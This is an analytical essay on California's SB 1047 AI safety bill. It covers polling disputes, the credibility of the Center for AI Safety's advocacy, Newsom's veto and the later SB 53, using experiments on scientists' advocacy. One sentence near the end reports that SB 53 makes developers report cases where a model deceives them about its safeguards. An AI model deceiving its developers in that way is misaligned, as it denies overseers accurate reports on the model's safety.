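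Readers had reason to check the AI Policy Institute's work. In the release for its July poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, the institute described a need for an organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and offered to fill it. It had also run a poll with Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, reported in *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. This doesn't make the institute's numbers wrong. However, the rise in support from 59 percent in July to 65 percent in August is smaller than the combined margin of error, about 7 points, so it doesn't show a surge over the summer.

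### What joint authorship fixed

Colson and Ball replaced the line about fearmongering with opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source models, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and even safety research. This represents the opponents' case much better. The question also mentioned audits, certification and lawsuits by the attorney general, none of which sounds especially appealing.

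The wording still gave each side some help. The question included the bill's full title, which contains "Safe and Secure Innovation", and put the supporters' arguments last. But it also referred to a new state board that would "regulate" AI models, which overstated the powers the board had left after the August amendments.

Ball and Colson could each have refused a phrase they thought was loaded, so their agreement makes it much less likely that slanted wording produced the 37-point lead. It also makes the institute's earlier polls more believable, because 62 to 25 is close to what it had found on its own. The Chamber's result seems to have come from the way it worded its question.

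The two men's agreement on wording did not remove every doubt. The respondents came from online panels of people who sign up to take surveys. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the electorate on traits such as education and race, but panel members may still differ from other voters in unmeasured ways, including their feelings about technology. Heavy weighting also makes a poll less precise. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, but the institute reported 5.2 for July, roughly what a random sample of 360 would give. The joint survey's margin was smaller, at 3.5 points.

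The AI Policy Institute also wrote the press release for the joint survey. The release put the most favorable ratio in the headline and called Ball an "anti-bill economist," although its own biography of him does not describe him as an economist. It quotes neither Ball nor Colson. Ball's name on the survey shows that he accepted the questions, not that he endorsed the institute's reading of the answers.

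Even agreed wording is only one of several ways to ask a question. The polls used three different questions about whether California should act or leave AI to the federal government.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | California should lead on regulation, or should avoid harsh regulation | 57% to 16% for leading |
| Chamber, August | AI policy is best addressed at the federal level, or at the state level | 51% to 25% for federal |
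| AI Policy Institute, with Ball, September | California should lead if Congress remains inactive, or only the federal government should act | 47% to 34% for California |

A voter could consistently take the majority side in all three by preferring a national law but wanting a state law until there is a national one.

### From 37 points to 15

Another question in the joint survey set out more of each side's arguments and asked which side voters agreed with, and the lead shrank from 37 points to 26. When a further question named prominent people and groups on each side, the lead fell to 15 points.

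| What voters considered | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill, with brief arguments | 62–25 | 68 in favor | 58 in favor | 53 in favor |
| Longer arguments | 54–28 | 61–24 | – | 46–35 |
| Named supporters and opponents | 48–33 | 50–32 | 45–28 | 47–38 |

The opponents' names were not clearly more persuasive than the supporters'. The supporters included Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk, the Los Angeles Times, a large union and most of the legislature. The opponents included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, and unnamed academic groups, startups and investors.

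However, half of the 22-point fall had already appeared in the question without names. The question with names also repeated earlier arguments and added new ones, such as the complaint that the bill's language was vague. It asked people which side they agreed with, whereas the first question had asked whether they supported the bill. Someone can like a bill and still find its critics more convincing on a particular point. If voters answered the questions in the order of the release, they had also read two rounds of objections before they saw any names.

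The endorsers' names may have affected the answers, judging by the party figures. Between the second and third questions, agreement with the supporters fell by 11 points among Democrats and rose by one among Republicans. Democrats may have followed Pelosi or been put off by Musk, but the survey can't distinguish these explanations because everyone saw both full lists. It also can't measure the credibility of CAIS, which was not on the supporters' list. A cleaner test would randomly split the sample in half and ask both halves the same question, adding one endorser's name for only one half.

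### How firm was the support?

Most respondents were probably forming an opinion on the spot. In the Chamber's poll, 87 percent had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but neither its published questions nor the institute's July survey covered whether respondents had heard of SB 1047. In the July survey, 38 percent still weren't sure how their legislators should vote after reading descriptions of eight of the bill's provisions and both sides' arguments. Forty-seven percent wanted a yes vote, 12 points fewer than had supported the bill at the start of the survey.

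The USC poll is the best evidence that supporters outnumbered opponents, because its researchers had no part in the campaign. It showed supporters ahead by 42 points, with more than a quarter of voters on neither side. USC published the result on 30 September, a day after the veto.

Other polls had similar results but are less useful. According to the Economic Security Project's release, a poll by the Latino Community Foundation (2024) found that 75 percent of Latino voters in California supported SB 1047. The bill's sponsors counted the foundation among its backers. In a 2025 survey of 1,601 adults, Carnegie California (2025) found that Californians wanted the government to require safety tests and a detailed plan for preventing harm. SB 1047 was based on the same idea, but it also included penalties and thresholds that the survey left out.

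The bill's popularity also protected it less than its supporters hoped. In a July poll, 47 percent of respondents said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would not affect their vote, and the AI Policy Institute itself acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other issues. Newsom had less to fear from voters than the legislators did, because term limits barred him from running for governor again.

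## What open advocacy did to credibility

The polls measured voters' opinions of SB 1047, not of the organizations promoting it, and a legislator can like a bill while distrusting its sponsor. There are three competing explanations for what happened to the sponsors' credibility.

One worry about open advocacy is that it discredits a research body. Once CAIS had a lobbying arm, people would treat its research as lobbying too. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, separates two versions of this worry. A scientist who campaigns might lose the trust of the public or of other scientists, who are the only people able to judge whether the work is objective.

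On a more relaxed view, declared advocacy does little harm because listeners can allow for it, while a hidden interest does real damage when it comes out. If so, Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan should have hurt CAIS more than the sponsorship of SB 1047 did.

Some of the bill's disappointed supporters were more cynical. They thought credibility mattered little, because Newsom listened to friends and donors.

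All three could be partly right, since they concern different audiences. CAIS might have kept legislators' trust, lost some researchers' trust, and failed to persuade Newsom for unrelated reasons.

### How legislators voted

Both houses passed the bill by large majorities even though a research group, the Action Fund, had publicly sponsored it. The Assembly voted after the dispute over Gray Swan.

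The votes are much weaker evidence that legislators trusted the Action Fund. Democrats held about three-quarters of the seats in both houses, and Wiener is a Democrat. A member might have voted for the bill out of loyalty to him, because of CalCompute, or because a poll suggested that constituents wanted it. Party loyalty did not win every Democrat's vote, though, since the party held about 60 Assembly seats and only 48 members voted for the bill, leaving roughly a dozen Democrats or more who did not.

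Committee staff came closer to showing trust in CAIS when they quoted its statement on extinction as evidence of the danger. But they may have relied more on the statement's prominent signatories than on CAIS.

Senate votes against the bill grew from one in May to nine in August, even though Wiener had softened the text, while votes in favor fell by only two. The investors' campaign, Li's article, Pelosi's opposition and the dispute over Gray Swan all happened in between, so nobody can trace the eight extra votes against the bill to any one of them.

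The clearest case of a politician relying on an expert's name in 2024 came from the bill's opponents. Pelosi's statement against the bill, quoted in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher." The same passage includes a complaint that the statements from Congress did not mention her startup, World Labs. Pelosi cited Li even though Li openly opposed the bill and had a business interest.

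### What Newsom wrote

Newsom (2024) did not name any sponsor of the bill, researcher or study in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He called the bill well-intentioned and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted developers to adopt safety protocols and bad actors to face "severe consequences." He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, or no role for California in solving it.

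Newsom disagreed with several of the bill's opponents. Chamber of Progress had called the threats baseless, and OpenAI had urged him to leave AI regulation to the federal government, as Brice reported. Newsom answered that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing. He also publicly sided with the sponsors on whether the danger was real, the subject CAIS knew best.

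He disagreed with them about the bill's design. He thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He would not "settle for a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

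Newsom did not define that phrase in the message, but he probably meant a study of how fast models' abilities are growing and which dangers are likely to follow. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports his emailed statement that he was working with Li and others on such an analysis of frontier models.

This was a partly fair criticism of the case for SB 1047, because Wiener's letter to Lofgren had relied mainly on expert opinion. But Newsom cited no evidence for his own prediction about small models. He pointed to risk studies that the federal U.S. AI Safety Institute and his own agencies were still conducting.

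In his veto message, Governor Newsom criticized the quality of the evidence but did not suggest that biased people had supplied it. That is weak evidence that he trusted the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, because a governor who privately distrusted a nonprofit would have little to gain by saying so in a formal message to the legislature.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence, and said he would have welcomed Newsom's input while there was still time to change the text. If Newsom first asked for a trajectory analysis on the day of the veto, the sponsors never had a chance to provide one. That would fit the theory that his stated reasons were not his real ones, but it would also be ordinary, since governors often avoid committing themselves on a bill until it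 reaches their desk.

### Friends and donors

Astral Codex Ten set out the case that political ties decided the bill's fate. It described the investor Ron Conway as one of Newsom's closest allies and biggest donors. In 2021, Conway helped organize technology companies against the attempt to recall Newsom and gave $200,000 to the campaign against it. He "apparently lobbied against the bill," and according to the blog, something similar was probably true of two other wealthy opponents, the investor Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan of Y Combinator.

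This account came from anonymous supporters of the bill, who had just lost and had no direct knowledge of Newsom's thinking. Conway's reasons for opposing the bill were also not fully clear, by the blog's own account. A 2021 donation shows that Conway had access to Newsom, but not what Conway told him about SB 1047 or whether it mattered.

Astral Codex Ten's better argument is that Newsom's stated reason was implausible. It doubted that anyone opposed the bill for regulating too few small models. This is slightly overstated, because CalChamber's coalition had made a similar complaint in April. But neither the coalition nor any other major opponent was asking Newsom to regulate those models.

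Newsom's later conduct also somewhat supports the suspicion. In 2025 he signed SB 53, whose main duties fall on a few rich companies that train the largest models, leaving the same gap he had criticized in SB 1047. He could reply that the gap matters less in a law that mostly requires disclosure, or that a year of expert advice changed his mind.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 in 2025 also suggests that his ties don't explain everything, since he still had some of the same friends and donors as when he vetoed SB 1047. The content of the bills must have mattered too, if only because his friends could accept a less strict one.

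Personal ties and credibility are hard to separate. A governor may believe an investor's warning about startups because he has known the investor for years. He would then be acting because he finds the investor credible, but his trust would be based on friendship rather than evidence.

### Experiments on scientists who advocate

Researchers can isolate the effect of advocacy on credibility in experiments, but not by observing political events. They show similar groups of people the same scientist, either with or without the advocacy, and compare how credible each group rates the scientist.

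In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to recommending a particular policy. A member of the team described the design in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*.

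ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* describes an experiment in which five of six posts did not harm the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues. The exception was a post in favor of building more nuclear power plants. About 200 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust but would probably have detected a large one.

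Kotcher, who had spent four years as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences, told Eos in *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* that scientists faced "a lot of normative pressure" against anything resembling advocacy. His results suggest that scientists disapprove of advocacy more than the public does. CAIS may therefore have risked more credibility with other researchers than with voters.

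*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested whether advocacy's effect on credibility depended on the policy advocated. In late 2015, 2,453 American adults each read a newspaper article by Dr. Wilson on one of four topics. The article only described a danger, also called for a law to warn the public about it, or also called for a law imposing requirements. For flu, the first law would put up signs about hand washing, and the second would make annual flu shots compulsory. The table shows the change in his credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with the article that only described the danger.

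| Topic | Law to warn the public | Law imposing requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 (significant) |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 (significant) | +0.26 (significant) |
| Climate change | +0.29 (significant) | +0.01 |

Wilson lost credibility in one of eight cases and gained it in three. The loss was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings varied from person to person. Beall and colleagues also found that their rating scale mistakenly had eight buttons but labels only from one to seven, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

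SB 1047 would have imposed requirements, and the results for laws of that kind were mixed. It would have been less intrusive than compulsory flu shots, at least for ordinary people, because its duties would have fallen on a handful of companies.

Credibility losses appear more consistently when scientists do more than recommend a policy. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed Americans profiles of two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In their first experiment, with 491 participants, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but found both scientists equally persuasive.

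In the second experiment, with 636 participants, the activist engaged in civil disobedience. Participants again gave the activist lower ratings and also trusted the scientist's field less. Thürmer and colleagues called these effects "small but reliable." Because everyone saw both profiles and could compare them, the activism may have been more noticeable than it would be in ordinary life.

Thürmer and colleagues distinguish activism from advocacy, in which scientists recommend solutions through conventional channels. The Action Fund did some of both. It engaged in advocacy when it helped draft a bill and testified at a hearing, but when it urged the public to contact legislators, it acted more like the activist in the first experiment.

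### Nature's endorsement of Biden

The largest loss of credibility came from an election endorsement. In 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read about the endorsement and half about the journal's new visual design.

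Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. When Zhang offered articles about vaccines and new COVID variants, 37 percent of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for one from *Nature*, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had learned of the endorsement. Those who had learned of it also trusted American scientists in general slightly less.

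Biden supporters gained only a little trust in *Nature*, and Zhang found little evidence that its endorsement of Biden changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. The journal therefore risked losing readers' trust without winning votes for Biden.

Zhang attributed the contrast with Kotcher's results to the kind of advocacy. Asking people to vote for a candidate goes further than supporting a policy, and half the country will take it as a sign that the journal is against them. SB 1047 did not divide people as clearly by party, since majorities in both parties supported it in the jointly written survey.

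Zhang also asked participants beforehand how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure of it. This supports the idea that unexpected partisanship does more harm than partisanship people already know about. By analogy, a legislator who saw the Action Fund listed as a sponsor had little left to discover about its aims, but could still have been surprised by Gray Swan. Another possible explanation for Zhang's result is that Trump supporters who expected the endorsement had less trust in *Nature* to lose.

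Beall and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rabinovich, Morton and Birney led some people to believe that climate scientists mostly want to inform the public and others to believe that they mostly want to persuade it. A persuasive message increased trust among people who expected persuasion and reduced it among people who expected information. CAIS's separate lobbying arm could have helped people know whether to expect information or persuasion, but only if they could tell the two organizations apart.

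### What people say they want

Surveys cover scientists in general. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was moderately high, at 3.62 on a 1-to-5 scale. Only 23 percent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, though many others were neutral.

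The survey was not an experiment, and people may approve of advocacy in principle but react badly when a scientist advocates something they dislike. It also defined scientists broadly, as people who study subjects such as medicine, physics and history, so few respondents would have been thinking of an organization that hires lobbyists.

Seventy-eight percent of people surveyed thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57 percent thought most scientists were honest. Cologna and colleagues recommended that scientists be more open about their funding. The Action Fund fell short of that recommendation because it did not name its donors.

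Even a research group that does no lobbying cannot assume that everyone considers it disinterested. *There is not one public*, a study of how Americans judge scientists, cites a 2016 Pew Research Center survey about climate research. Only 23 percent of adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced the research findings most of the time.

AI researchers start with lower public standing than most scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of American adults surveyed from 2023 to 2025 had a worse opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where some of the study's researchers work, reported no significant improvement between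 2024 and 2025.

This could have hurt or helped CAIS, because people who worry about unintended consequences might distrust everyone who works on AI, or they might put more trust in researchers who warn about those consequences. Walter and colleagues also found that political ideology predicted opinions of AI science much less well than opinions of climate science. An AI safety group therefore had less reason to fear the kind of partisan backlash that *Nature* faced in Zhang's experiment.

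In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans named AI researchers at nonprofits, university researchers and international bodies among the sources they trusted for guidance on AI safety, while one in five trusted nobody. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, so it had an interest in this result. The result also concerns nonprofits' researchers, and respondents might have answered differently about a nonprofit's lobbying arm.

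### From a fictional scientist to a lobbying group

None of these experiments involved an organization like the Action Fund. Dr. Wilson had no lobbyists, anonymous donors or company. Zhang tested a real institution, but it was a journal with more than a century of prestige, and Zhang noted that the results might not apply to other kinds of organizations.

Participants in these experiments were ordinary adults who read one or two short texts, whereas legislators and their staff deal with advocates every day and expect a sponsor to argue for its bill. They probably react less strongly to advocacy than the public does, but they may also routinely discount a sponsor's evidence.

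Most importantly, nobody in the experiment attacked Dr. Wilson. In California, opponents had the money and the motive to publicize a sponsor's weak points. An experiment that leaves out the criticism real advocacy provokes probably understates the damage to credibility.

A more direct test would be to show legislative staff the same CAIS research finding in several versions. One would mention only CAIS, another would add that its sister organization was sponsoring a related bill, and another would add that its director owned part of a company that might benefit. Comparing their ratings of the finding would help separate the effect of declared advocacy from that of a financial interest.

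The experiments on motives are the most useful for judging the Gray Swan dispute. Beall and colleagues summarize a long line of research in which people trust communicators less when they seem to act in their own interest and more when they seem to act against it. Hendrycks appeared to act against his interest when he gave up his stake. That might have won back some of the trust he had lost, but only among people who heard about the divestment as well as the accusation.

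### The governor's experts and SB 53

Newsom responded to the problem of evidence by setting up a new panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li led it with Jennifer Chayes, dean of the computing college at UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June.

Newsom's choice of Li is evidence against the view that advocacy discredits experts. She had campaigned publicly against SB 1047 less than two months before he announced the group, so he did not require its members to have stayed out of the fight. He may have objected to advocates on one side only, or he may have cared more about her standing as a scientist than about her article.

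The group did not endorse any bill. It recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify" and said that evidence of some dangers had grown even since its March draft, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*. Kohler and Klaus, who also worked at Carnegie, had used almost the same words to describe SB 1047 in October 2024. The governor's experts therefore recommended, in general terms, an approach that observers had already seen in the bill he vetoed.

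Wiener based SB 53 on the report. In July 2025 he announced amendments that would require the largest developers to publish information about their safety practices, and the sponsors presented these as the experts' own ideas. Encode AI (2025) said the amendments would "codify recommendations" from the group, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action referred to protections recommended by "Gov. Newsom's AI commission." The sponsors were reasonable in crediting the group with the ideas, but they made the link sound closer than it was, because the group had not endorsed the bill.

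The legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and Newsom signed it on the 29th, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Encode AI, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project |
| Main safety duty | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions |
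| Liability for harm | Attorney general could seek damages | No new liability |
| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
| Safety incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

The bill became law after the Action Fund had stepped back and an official panel had supplied the evidence, which on its face supports the view that a research group's advocacy had been a handicap.

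The sponsors changed less than it appears, though. Encode AI is the new name of Encode Justice, so two of the three sponsors were the same. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's main public advocate for SB 1047, had become Encode's general counsel and spoke for SB 53 in that role. Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who had all campaigned for the earlier bill, endorsed the new one, and its supporters named them in press releases. Wiener and his allies evidently thought these people were still useful as witnesses after their open advocacy.

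The difference in the bills' duties is a simpler explanation. A company that disliked SB 1047 because it might have to pay damages after a catastrophe had much less to fear from SB 53. Anthropic, which according to Brice had neither supported nor opposed the final version of SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. SB 53 was not milder in every respect, since it requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them about how well its safeguards are working. But reporting such a case costs far less than being liable for its consequences.

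In the summer of 2025, Congress considered blocking state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill. Encode says it organized five open letters against the proposal on behalf of more than 150 organizations. After the Senate's decision, it was harder for opponents to argue that California should wait for a federal law.

Newsom had also made it harder for himself to veto SB 53 by appointing the experts. Rejecting a bill based on their advice would have suggested that he did not trust his own panel. The group's authority probably helped the bill, but some of that authority came from the governor's choice of its leaders. An equally careful report from CAIS would not have put him in the same position.

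Too much changed between 2024 and 2025 to tell how much the sponsor mattered. The group recommended transparency rather than the liability rules of SB 1047. If it had recommended those rules and Newsom had then accepted them, that would have been good evidence that the sponsor had been the problem.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2025, soon after Newsom signed SB 53, a dispute over the motives of AI safety groups became public. On 10 October, Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home that summer with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. OpenAI had also subpoenaed Encode. Calvin said the company wanted his private communications with California legislators and others, and accused it of using a lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

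In the lawsuit, Elon Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from changing its corporate structure. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. He said the company had good reason to ask who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode.

OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the company had asked for the names of journalists, congressional offices and others his group had talked to about the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great."

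The same week, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that would suit it. His accusation against the company resembled those against the nonprofits, because each critic claimed that warnings about AI safety really served somebody's private interest.

OpenAI's question about Musk was relevant to the lawsuit, and companies routinely ask outsiders for documents in litigation. Its request for a list of the journalists a small nonprofit had spoken to is much harder to justify on those grounds. The answers would not have shown whether the groups were right about the danger of AI or the merits of SB 53.

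The dispute became public too late to affect Newsom's decision on SB 53, and no good measure exists of whether it changed anyone's opinion of the nonprofits. It may have hurt OpenAI as much as them. But it does show that critics went after the nonprofits' funding, which the law lets them keep largely private. OpenAI used subpoenas to ask about it, whereas Encode's sponsorship of two bills was already public. A group that published its donors' names could answer such questions quickly, though some donors would probably stop giving.
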